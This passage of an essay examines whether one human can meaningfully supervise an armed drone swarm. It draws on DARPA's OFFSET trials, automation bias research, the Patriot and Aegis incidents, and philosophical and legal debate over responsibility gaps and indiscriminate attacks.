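The experiments on neglect benevolence, the finding that a supervisor sometimes gets better results by waiting before sending a swarm a new command, concerned steering. A command that locks every weapon works on each drone separately and doesn't depend on the drones agreeing about anything, so there is no reason to wait before sending it. Neglect benevolence is a good reason to give a supervisor a weapon lock as well as a steering control, but it is weak evidence that supervisors can't stop a swarm.

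### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise a swarm comes from OFFSET, DARPA's programme of field trials. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two people who took turns as swarm commander in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. It concluded that a single person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

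On the main days of the study, the commander had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander could not see the robots directly, but a virtual-reality headset showed the swarm on a three-dimensional model of the town. Before each mission the team prepared a plan, which the commander started in stages. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software would choose suitable robots nearby. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play.

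Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. The researchers classed 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. On one two-hour shift the share was 6.1 per cent. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

The study therefore shows that group commands can get round the fan-out limit outside the laboratory. However, the overload figure may be too low. Adams and colleagues expected visual work to be one of the main demands on the commander, but they couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system since 2017, and an ordinary soldier would not know it nearly as well.

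The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger and passed on instructions about what to do next. An army that counts only the person giving the orders will therefore underestimate how many people it needs. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who followed the mission without commanding the swarm directly, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, and an engineer who monitored the radio network and the condition of individual robots.

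For the farmer on the tractor, the most important limitation is how the robots recognised targets. The organisers put printed codes around the town to represent hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and other objects. Each robot read a code and looked up its meaning. No civilian could look like a fighter, so the commander never had to decide whether the software had identified a target correctly. The trials tested whether one person could assign tasks to a hundred robots, but didn't test whether that person could check as many targets.

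The nearest thing to such checking was choosing vehicles one by one. During one shift, the software kept assigning real and simulated drones to the same tasks. The commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew beside the real ones. He said he felt "red lined" when he had to keep choosing vehicles himself. The other commander did not recall overload affecting his performance, but one of the two called selecting single vehicles tedious and error-prone.

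On the shift with the most robots, the two commanders worked together and divided the town between them. The commander the researchers monitored never reached the overload range, which suggests that a second supervisor helps. The evidence is weak, though, because radio failures kept many of the robots on the ground for part of that shift.

### Believing the software, or no longer watching it

A supervisor who has time to check a target may still approve a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments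 that never failed contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

Supervisors find it harder to keep checking carefully when the software is usually right. If 97 of every 100 targets that the swarm proposes are armoured vehicles, a supervisor who approves everything at a glance will be right 97 times. The three mistakes look much like the correct proposals, and the supervisor gets little practice in finding them. Each careful check also leaves less time for later ones, so the supervisor always has a reason to be less careful.

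Supervisors can also lose attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They were noticeably worse at spotting the double steps after the first half hour. A single half-hour mission might end before this mattered much, but by the end of the sixth mission of the day a supervisor has been watching for three hours. Adams and colleagues warn that performance tends to decline when people have too little to do as well as when they have too much, and a swarm that works well leaves its supervisor very little to do.

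Training and better displays can reduce both problems. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An army could do the same with recorded pictures of tractors. It would learn how often its supervisors catch a mistake, which is a more useful measure than whether they were present. This would be easier in training than in battle, where every false picture takes time the supervisor needs for real ones.

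### Late pictures and lost messages

Even an alert supervisor needs the picture to arrive in time. Suppose a drone starts its attack on a tractor from 600 metres away and flies at 30 metres a second, so it would strike after 20 seconds. The picture takes one second to arrive, the check takes 15, the abort command takes one and the drone needs two to turn away, for a total of 19 seconds. The supervisor can save the tractor with one second to spare, but only by starting the check as soon as the picture appears.

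In one part of the experiment with 21 participants, Walker and colleagues delayed the picture by ten seconds and the commands by another ten. The attack in the example would be over long before an abort arrived with those delays. Participants found an average of 16.71 targets, compared with 19.86 without a delay. When the display also predicted where each robot would be when a command took effect, the average rose to 18.86, which was not significantly different from the average without a delay.

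That is encouraging for defenders of supervision, but the program simply assumed that each robot would keep the same speed and direction. The robots moved at half a metre a second, so they covered ten metres in the 20 seconds between an order and the first sign of its effect. In that time, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover 600 metres, and enemy fire could make the whole swarm change direction.

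A delay is worse if the supervisor can't tell how long it is. During some OFFSET shifts, the robots' reported positions were at least 30 seconds out of date. The commanders knew this and kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one of them told the researchers. That risk was acceptable with unarmed robots in a mock town, but with the same delay, a supervisor of 40 armed drones would be watching events that were already over.

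Jamming can cut off both the picture and the command link, or only one of them, because the supervisor's transmitter and the drones' transmitters are in different places and may use different frequencies. If only the command link is lost, a supervisor could see the tractor clearly but be unable to intervene.

### What an abort does to a drone that cannot hear it

An abort command has to reach every drone, which is much harder than reaching most of them. In the outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues, about 40 per cent of radio messages never arrived. At that rate, one abort broadcast would reach 24 of 40 drones on average. Five broadcasts would almost certainly reach any particular drone, but would have only about a two in three chance of reaching all 40. Ten broadcasts would raise that chance above 99 per cent if messages were lost independently, which is unlikely under jamming.

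An abort that reaches only part of a swarm may do little to reduce wrong attack decisions. Suppose half of the 40 drones receive it and leave. The other 20 carry on with fewer neighbours, and under the majority rule their average chance of wrongly deciding to attack a tractor rises from about 2.6 to about 4.7 per cent. If every drone still in the area examines one tractor, the expected number of wrong decisions falls by only about a tenth, from 1.04 to 0.94.

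What the remaining drones do depends on the default that someone programmed into them for a lost link:

| Default | What it achieves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Ends the attack and recovers the drone | Jamming is enough to end the mission; a drone with a false position may fly the wrong way while armed |
| Land | Ends the attack quickly, with little need to navigate | Leaves a live warhead where a farmer may find it, or a drone for the enemy to study |
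| Continue | The mission survives jamming | Nobody can stop the attack |

Returning is generally the safest default for people on the ground, and landing is useful for a drone that can no longer determine its position. An army that expects jamming has a strong reason to prefer that its drones continue, since otherwise the enemy could defeat the whole swarm with a transmitter.

As a compromise, a drone that loses its link could keep searching with its weapon locked, or complete only an attack that a person had already approved. Engineers can also reverse the way an abort works, so that each drone must receive a permission signal every few seconds and locks its weapon if the signal stops. The supervisor could then stop a drone by withholding permission, even if the drone could no longer receive commands. The drone would need to verify that the signal was genuine, or the enemy could send permission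 too.

This arrangement satisfies the need for a link because losing the link has the same effect as an abort. It doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't noticed the mistake. It also gives the enemy an easy way to disarm the swarm, so a commander who adopts it accepts more failed missions in return for control.

### Patriot and Aegis

Armies have used supervised weapons against aircraft and missiles for decades. The American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March it destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew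 had little information from other units. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and believed they were defending themselves.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had a working link to their weapon and far fewer objects to watch than the supervisor of a swarm. They failed because they had no good way to find out that the classification was wrong, and little time to look for one. This supports the critics, since more screens or a faster radio link to the launcher would not have saved the Tornado.

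On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system displayed a missile that did not exist, and the people in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. They did not understand that this order would make the system fire. It was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without any further decision.

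Commanders of the ship-based Aegis system write rules for each mission, so they can decide more in advance. A rule might permit automatic fire only at objects approaching the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height. Hours before an airliner appears, the commander can consider how fast and high airliners usually fly, with time to consult other people and a map. The supervisor then has fewer kinds of mistake to catch in the last minute.

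Limits set in advance don't prevent mistakes in the decisions left to people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Data from the cruiser's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Vincennes crew misread correct information, whereas the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado accepted an incorrect classification.

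Neither system is a very good guide to a swarm that roams over farmland. An air-defence crew sits close to its weapon and can usually communicate with it by cable. The battery or ship is in a known place, and its commanders can try to keep friendly and civilian aircraft away from it. Most of what flies straight at it at high speed is dangerous. A swarm searching for vehicles has to operate at a distance from its supervisor, connected by radio, among residents who don't know it is coming.

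In one respect, though, supervising a swarm should be easier than supervising air defence, because stopping is usually less dangerous. If the 40 drones wrongly hold their fire, some armoured vehicles usually get away, whereas an air-defence crew that makes the same mistake may let a missile kill the people it is protecting. An army can reasonably make its searching swarms stop whenever there is doubt, unless the vehicles are about to attack its own troops.

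### Approval in name only

The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine warns that human approval can be "preserved in name" after the conditions that made it meaningful are gone. Its main example is Avengers, software that searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons. People validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials say the software is meant to filter information for human judgment, not replace that judgment.

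A fairly small staff could handle 12,000 checks a week. At 15 seconds each, the checks would take 50 hours, which two people could share. At five minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours and need about 25 people working 40 hours a week. Whether the checks are genuine depends on how many people do them, how long each one takes and whether the targets arrive steadily or all at once. The article gives none of this information. It says rubber-stamping has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza, but describes no case in Ukraine.

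Reports on Ukraine's small swarms give more specific reasons to doubt how much a supervisor can control. An operator who can transmit to Swarmer's drones only once a minute may have properly approved the mission and still have almost no power to stop a particular bomb. Longo argues that operators can remain formally responsible after they lose the practical means to interrupt a system, and that blame then tends to fall on whoever is closest to it.

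Armies could find out whether human approval is a real check by recording how long supervisors look at each target, how many they reject and how often an abort arrives in time. If a supervisor approves 500 targets in a row at two seconds each, it is more likely that they weren't checking than that the software was excellent.

### When the second premise holds

How many attacks a supervisor can check depends on how they are spread over the mission. If the 20 attacks were evenly spaced over the half hour, one would begin every 90 seconds. A supervisor who took 15 seconds to check each would be busy for a sixth of the time and could check them all. The supervisor could also stop any of them, given a good picture, a working link and a drone that could still turn away. If all 20 attacks began within a minute, the supervisor would have time to check at most four.

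One supervisor is least able to control a swarm when it makes many attacks close together, among objects its software can mistake for one another, while an enemy jams the link and the drones continue by default. This case is not unusual, because armies value swarms partly for their ability to strike with many drones at once. A faster supervisor would make little difference. To make supervision work, the commander would have to slow the attacks, add supervisors, or make the drones stop by default.

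The premise is much weaker for the swarm's behaviour as a group. One person can probably see that the swarm is drifting towards the village or has lost half its members, and can lock every weapon if the link works. In the invented case, the supervisor had reason to lock the weapons when the losses began, before any drone had chosen a tractor. Even after the first wrong strike, an abort could have protected the tractors not yet attacked.

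## Whether a supervisor can be morally responsible

Suppose the supervisor never sent that abort, and one of the drones killed a farmer on his tractor. The critics conclude that she cannot bear the responsibility her role assigns, since their third premise limits responsibility to what people could foresee and control. But that premise doesn't hold for every meaning of "responsible".

### Four kinds of responsibility

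People can mean four things when they say that the supervisor was responsible for the farmer's death:

- Causing it: what she did or failed to do contributed to the death.
- Being accountable for a role: she has to explain what happened on her watch.
- Being blameworthy: she deserves resentment, censure or punishment.
- Owing repair: she has to apologise, compensate the family or help to prevent another death.

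Something can cause a death without understanding anything. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, holds that volcanoes and robots can cause harm, but that robots can't be morally responsible for it. In the invented case, the enemy gunners who left some drones without neighbours also helped to cause the farmer's death.

A person's role can make them accountable for events they didn't foresee. A head teacher, for example, has to explain an accident on a school trip even if she wasn't there. People can also have a duty to repair harm they aren't to blame for. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate. If the drug does enough good, the company may be right to sell it but still owe those patients compensation.

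The third premise is therefore plausible for blame but not for accountability. An army can require the supervisor to report what she saw and did even if she could not have stopped the drone. The critics' argument can show at most that it would be unfair to blame her. That still matters, because an army that gives someone the job of preventing wrong attacks will be inclined to blame her when one happens.

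### When blame is fair

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that for someone to be responsible for an action, they must know the particular facts surrounding it and be able to choose freely among alternatives. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm obscures the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. A supervisor whose picture of the swarm is 30 seconds old is in a similar but milder position.

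A person can meet these conditions some time before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but could have chosen not to drive. Likewise, a supervisor who skipped the briefing on how heavy losses affect the swarm can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know. Ignorance is an excuse only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to find out.

Longo draws on research into human oversight to list four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two are much the same as control and knowledge. An exhausted supervisor may have both and still lack self-control, and a supervisor the army has posted only to satisfy a rule may not intend to check anything.

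### Matthias on machines that learn

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. If someone burns down a house with an ordinary candle, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this division works because the operating instructions tell the operator what to expect, and so pass control from one to the other. He argues that learning machines break the arrangement:

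1. It is unjust to blame people for what they could not sufficiently control.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control it.
3. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable and are not faults in the product.
4. People often cannot supervise it, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
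5. Society will not give such machines up.
6. So these machines will cause some harms for which nobody is justly to blame.

One of his examples is a learning lift system that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

This argument only partly fits the 40 drones. Engineers can freeze their software before launch, so the drones need not learn by trial and error over farmland. Matthias accepts that programmers are responsible for every error in ordinary programs, which people write line by line. But he assumes that a programmer who knows every line also controls what the machine does. A programmer can know every line of the code in a swarm and still not know how the group will behave, even if none of the drones learns.

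His point about supervision applies more directly. He thinks no person could control a group of 16 lifts in a 90-storey building in real time, and a supervisor would face the same difficulty with 20 attacks in one minute. The claim that society can't do without such machines is much weaker for weapons. A rural clinic without a pathologist may have no alternative to a diagnostic machine, but a commander can usually decide not to launch.

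Matthias says that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. That seems fair when the people who share the cost also chose the technology, but the farmer had no say in whether an army would fly a swarm over his fields.

### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He regards this as the least respect that people owe their enemies, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. It does so for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error.

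Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmer. If the makers warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. And if the machine learns and makes its own choices, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander. If the weapon is merely hard to predict, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible for the people it kills by mistake. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and blame becomes unfair.
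- The machine. Blame makes sense only if punishment does, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow doubts that machines ever will. A machine that could suffer in the right way would count as a person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would put another person at risk.

He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make enough decisions of their own to escape their commanders' control but don't understand enough to be blamed for what they do.

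By Sparrow's own account, the 40 drones are closer to artillery than to child soldiers. They classify vehicles and divide up the work, but they have no aims of their own that could conflict with their orders, and voting doesn't give them any. The attack on the tractor was also a mistake, unlike the bombing in his example. The commander of such a swarm therefore can't use Sparrow's argument as an excuse.

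His view of landmines gives critics a better argument. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. The same could be true of a swarm that attacks whatever fits its target profile. A commander who has found out that some tractors fit the profile, and roughly how many are in the square, has at least made a decision about the risk to farmers, whereas a commander who never asked has left it to chance.

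Sparrow grants that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He does not expect this arrangement to last, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio links. He also points out that the people who make the final decision may depend on software to identify what they are looking at, so a supervisor's approval can rest on a judgment she did not make.

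### Forty drones and many people

An attack by a swarm can be hard to explain even if every drone in it is simple. If three drones decide by majority vote, two that misclassify a tractor are enough to cause an attack on it. If exactly two are wrong, correcting either one would have prevented the attack, but if all three are wrong, correcting only one would not have. All three are wrong in about one in 28 of these mistaken attacks if each drone errs 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and in almost all of them if the drones copy one another.

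Burak Oktenli notes in a Lieber Institute article that when success depends on the group, no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation respected the law. If one lead drone decides and the rest follow, the decision is easier to find. But the followers repeat the leader's mistakes, so investigators have to ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the others would do.

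People can also be in the position of the three drones. If a mission needs approval from two of three officers and all three approve it, each can truthfully say that refusing would have made no difference. This is a poor excuse, because every member of a firing squad could say the same, and that would not mean that nobody killed the prisoner.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the relevant knowledge is divided between people. Suppose a test engineer knows that nobody has tested the swarm after heavy losses, and an intelligence officer knows that the enemy can shoot down half of it. Neither knows both facts, so neither can foresee the danger, although the army has both. Blame then depends on whether someone had the duty to put the two facts together. If nobody did, whoever organised the work is at fault.

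Longo describes how each person in the chain can pass responsibility on. Designers say that they built only an early framework, testers that the system met its requirements, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted by itself. He also reports a distinction between four responsibility gaps: nobody is to blame, nobody can explain the decision to others, no public body gives citizens an explanation, or nobody is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. An army can do most about the last gap, because it can decide before launch who must prevent the harm.

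Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command solves the problem, since it already distributes responsibility among many people. In Longo's example of how duties might be divided for a swarm, engineers would have to show uncertainty clearly on the screen, the operator would monitor the swarm and decide when to intervene, the commander would set the objectives and the acceptable risk, and the organisation would provide training and procedures. Longo adds that responsibility should match each person's actual ability and authority. By that standard, an army cannot make the supervisor responsible for attacks it gave her no means of stopping.

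Longo notes that no one person controls the whole process in ordinary military targeting either. So the involvement of many people in a swarm's attack doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap that is unique to swarms.

### The decision to launch

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that autonomous weapons create a troubling responsibility gap. He argues that if the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility itself, and people might wrong it by switching it off. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people involved, to the extent that they "knew or should have known" about the harm and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the journal article from which he took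 much of this argument, calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

Child soldiers seem to be a counterexample, because they make decisions without being fully responsible. Simpson and Müller have an answer that does not depend on Robillard's strict either-or. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps no one was fully responsible. But when child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm the children were clearly responsible. Simpson and Müller think it is negligent to give someone a dangerous task they aren't competent to do, such as letting a learner drive alone. So even if a weapon were almost a moral agent, the people who sent it would still be responsible.

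In his later *Robots and respect*, Sparrow considers a related objection, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He says its strongest version depends on regarding the robot itself as doing the killing. If the people who order the robot into action do the killing, and the robot is only their means, that version loses its basis. Drones that classify vehicles are hard to see as anything more than a means.

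A person can be to blame for a death without controlling who the victim is. Someone who poisons one of six glasses and lets the guests choose is still a murderer. The commander's purpose is very different from the poisoner's, but the commander does control whether the drones fly, even if not which vehicles they attack.

Miller agrees that people who deploy a weapon are responsible for the unjust harm it causes if they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. He adds that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. He thinks unpredictability is a matter of degree. A weapon that does not learn during its mission, carries a small warhead and flies a few kilometres over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago may be under acceptable human control. On that view, flying the same 40 drones over worked farmland is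 a much more serious decision.

These replies support the commander's responsibility more strongly than the supervisor's. The supervisor may have started her shift after the launch, in which case she did not choose to launch the swarm. The replies also leave open how much blame the commander deserves. Two commanders might launch identical swarms on the same information, and one swarm might kill a farmer while the other harms nobody. Some philosophers would blame both commanders equally because they took the same risk, and others would blame the first more, though on either view only the first has a bereaved family to compensate.

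Robillard's exception for genuine accidents is also narrower than it might seem, because an army that knows swarms sometimes fail in unexpected ways can't treat each such failure as a complete surprise.

A commenter on Robillard's article pointed out that even if someone is always responsible in principle, it may be impossible to find out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise says that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. Good records would help. Oktenli wants them to show when the drones' sensors disagreed, the probability the software assigned to each classification and when each step took place. With such a record, investigators could tell whether the drone that struck the tractor had lost its neighbours. They would still need other evidence to find out what was in the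 field, since an enemy can feed a swarm false information that leaves its records consistent.

### A risk for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller think that a robot could kill a civilian without anyone being to blame, and that this need not make the robot impermissible. Their first example is a bridge that collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if the bridge met the required standard and collapsed in the kind of flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. They call the degree of reliability a system must achieve its tolerance level.

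The tolerance level for a robot might allow it to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. If the regulators, engineers and commanders had all met their obligations, nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths. In Simpson and Müller's terms, such an attack would infringe the civilians' right not to be killed but not violate it, because using the robot was permissible overall.

They set two conditions for this. The robot must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

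The risk must also be fairly distributed. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 are expected to die. One policy reduces the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller reject it because it makes some people less safe to protect others. Another policy removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million. It treats people unequally, but everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think robots could have this effect in war by removing the risk to one side's soldiers and reducing the risk to the other side's civilians.

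They expected that within a decade or so robots would be able to patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat patterns. The 40 drones have a very similar task. If the only alternative to the swarm is a bombardment with a 5 per cent chance of killing a farmer, a swarm with a 2 per cent chance makes farmers safer. The risk is still higher than it needs to be if engineers could easily have stopped drones from attacking when they had no neighbours.

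The army also needs to know that the figure is 2 per cent. It often can't make a reliable estimate for a decentralized swarm facing an enemy, and then it can't show that farmers are safer. The comparison with a bombardment assumes that the bombardment would otherwise have happened. If the army attacks the area only because it has a swarm, the farmer would have been safer without it.

Matthias rejects this kind of appeal to statistics. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, that doesn't rule out errors or help us decide who is responsible for them. Simpson and Müller can reply that not every error has to be someone's fault, but that doesn't give the farmer's family the answer Sparrow thinks they deserve.

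The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by taking responsibility for it, much as they can give permission by saying that they do. They can do this after the harm has happened, even if they were not at fault. A commander who tells a victim's family "I will answer for this" would then owe them an explanation. Saying this would neither make the commander blameworthy nor remove any blame the commander already deserved. Taking responsibility has to be voluntary. If an army made all supervisors sign a form accepting responsibility for the swarm, it would be using them to protect people who had more control than they did.

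### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

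The supervisor is an obvious person to hold responsible because her name is in the log, she was watching the screen, and she had an abort command. Longo warns that requiring a person in the loop can make matters worse by shifting responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. To avoid this, investigators would have to ask what she could have done in the time she had.

In a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas in a moral crumple zone someone is blamed unfairly. A gap may make unfair blame more likely, because the public wants someone to answer for a death and the nearest operator is easy to find. The critics are right that a supervisor without real control should not take the blame, but the people who gave her an impossible job may deserve it, because they may have had plenty of control.

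Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing risk is that commanders higher up the chain will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. A supervisor can make that easier, because a commander who would hesitate to launch an unsupervised swarm may worry less if someone is watching it, even if that person could not stop an attack.

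### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers have tried to specify what people must arrange in advance so that someone can fairly answer for a weapon. The usual term is meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires people to have enough influence over a weapon's use of force to answer for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Longo applies to swarms:

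- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts their own responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to direct every drone. One way to test for tracking is to ask whether the swarm would behave differently if the facts or reasons changed. If the commander excluded the village from the square before launch, the weapon locks would respond, provided the drones' positions were accurate. If farmers began harvesting ten minutes into the mission, the drones would respond only if the supervisor knew about it and could send a new instruction. If the software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the drones would not be responding to the facts.

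Tracking can get worse during a flight. A drone that has lost its neighbours is less able to distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. When jamming cuts the link, the supervisor can't pass on any new reason to hold fire. Drones that lock their weapons when they lose the link still respond to one important reason to hold fire, that nobody can correct a mistake any longer.

In the invented case, tracing could fail even if everyone did their own work well. The engineer knows that isolated drones make more mistakes but doesn't know where the army will send them. The commander knows that the square contains farmland but has never heard of the composition rule. The supervisor may know neither. A briefing before launch could fix this by making sure the commander knows both facts.

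Longo allows either a person or an institution to have the required understanding, which makes the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy. The army as a whole already had all the facts it needed, but this would not have helped the farmer unless someone had put them together.

The two conditions are more useful for judging a system than for blaming a person. A swarm can fail to track the reasons against harming farmers even if nobody was negligent. A swarm can also do what a reckless commander wants, so the definition of tracking needs the word "moral". People still have to decide what risk to farmers the mission could justify.

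### Three versions of the tractor attack

In one version of the case, the supervisor had three seconds and no link, so she had no time to check the target and the drones could not have received an abort command. None of these theories gives a good reason to blame her for failing to stop the strike. She still has to report what she saw and when the link failed. Her earlier conduct might deserve criticism if the losses began while she still had a link and engineers had warned her that nobody had tested the swarm in that condition. She might also have refused a post that gave her so little power, though soldiers are rarely free to do that.

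Responsibility then moves to the people who decided what the drones would do without a link. If the commander expected jamming and told the drones to continue, the decision was the commander's. If the designers made continuing the default and failed to mention it, they are more to blame. Robillard and Miller would ask what each party knew or should have known. Simpson and Müller would ask whether locking the weapons would have been safer and feasible. Matthias's argument would lead to a responsibility gap only if the designers and the commander also lacked sufficient control, which is hard to claim about a setting that someone chose in advance.

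In another version, she had a minute and a working link, and ignored a warning that the drone approaching the tractor had lost its neighbours. Checking the target and aborting the attack would have taken about 19 seconds. She had enough time, power and information to save the farmer, so the critics' second premise is false here, and she is to blame unless she has a good excuse. She might have been checking other targets, or 199 of the 200 similar warnings on her screen that day might have been false. Longo recommends distinguishing overload from a culpable breach of the rules, and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. If she had learned to ignore warnings because so many were false, much of the responsibility would move to the designers of the alarm and to the officers who kept using it.

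The supervisor's fault would not reduce the commander's, because blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If the commander was reckless to launch the swarm, that remains true whether or not the supervisor could have prevented the result. Compensation is different, because the family's loss is limited and several people can share the cost.

In the last version, the commander knew that there was a 2 per cent chance of such an attack and launched. The commander could foresee the kind of harm, though not which farmer would die, and could have prevented it by not launching. Here the theories give different answers:

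| View | What it implies about the commander |
|---|---|
| Sparrow | Responsible for the death, as with a stray artillery shell |
| Robillard and Miller | Responsible for knowingly taking the risk, if the harm was unjust |
| Simpson and Müller | Not to blame if the swarm was safer for civilians than the alternative and as safe as feasible |
| Matthias | The 2 per cent figure does not settle who is responsible |

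Some of this disagreement is about words. Sparrow wants someone who can answer for the death, and a commander who had good reasons to launch can do that without being to blame. Simpson and Müller could accept this. They differ from a stricter critic over whether the farmer's family can complain that the commander wronged him. Simpson and Müller say the family cannot if an alternative would have been more dangerous for the farmer. A critic can reply that the farmer was still killed, and that he never agreed to that trade-off.

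If an army flies 50 missions that each carry this 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one such attack is about 64 per cent. Each commander may have taken a small risk, but whoever approved the whole campaign accepted that a death was more likely than not. If the designers measured a 2 per cent risk but told the commander it was 0.1 per cent, much of the responsibility shifts to the designers. Sparrow excuses makers for a known limitation only if they have made it clear.

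The supervisor's responsibility also depends on what she knew. If the commander gave her the figure and she had a working link, she had reason to look especially closely at anything that might be a tractor. If he kept it from her, she was watching for a danger nobody had described to her, and he is partly to blame for what she missed.

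## Who answers for a swarm under the laws of war

What people could foresee and control also matters in law. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

These rules bind people and states, so a commander can't escape them by letting a drone choose the target. But breaking one of them is not always a crime, so a court could find the attack on the farmer unlawful and still be unable to convict anyone.

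### When an attack is indiscriminate

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is of a nature to strike military and civilian objects without distinction for one of these reasons:

- Nobody directs it at a specific military objective.
- It uses a weapon that nobody can direct at one.
- It uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

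The usual example of a weapon with unlimited effects is a disease, which spreads to people nobody aimed it at. The 40 drones' effects are limited, because their weapons lock outside the square and after 30 minutes. But a swarm that stayed within those limits and struck every vehicle in the square would still be indiscriminate.

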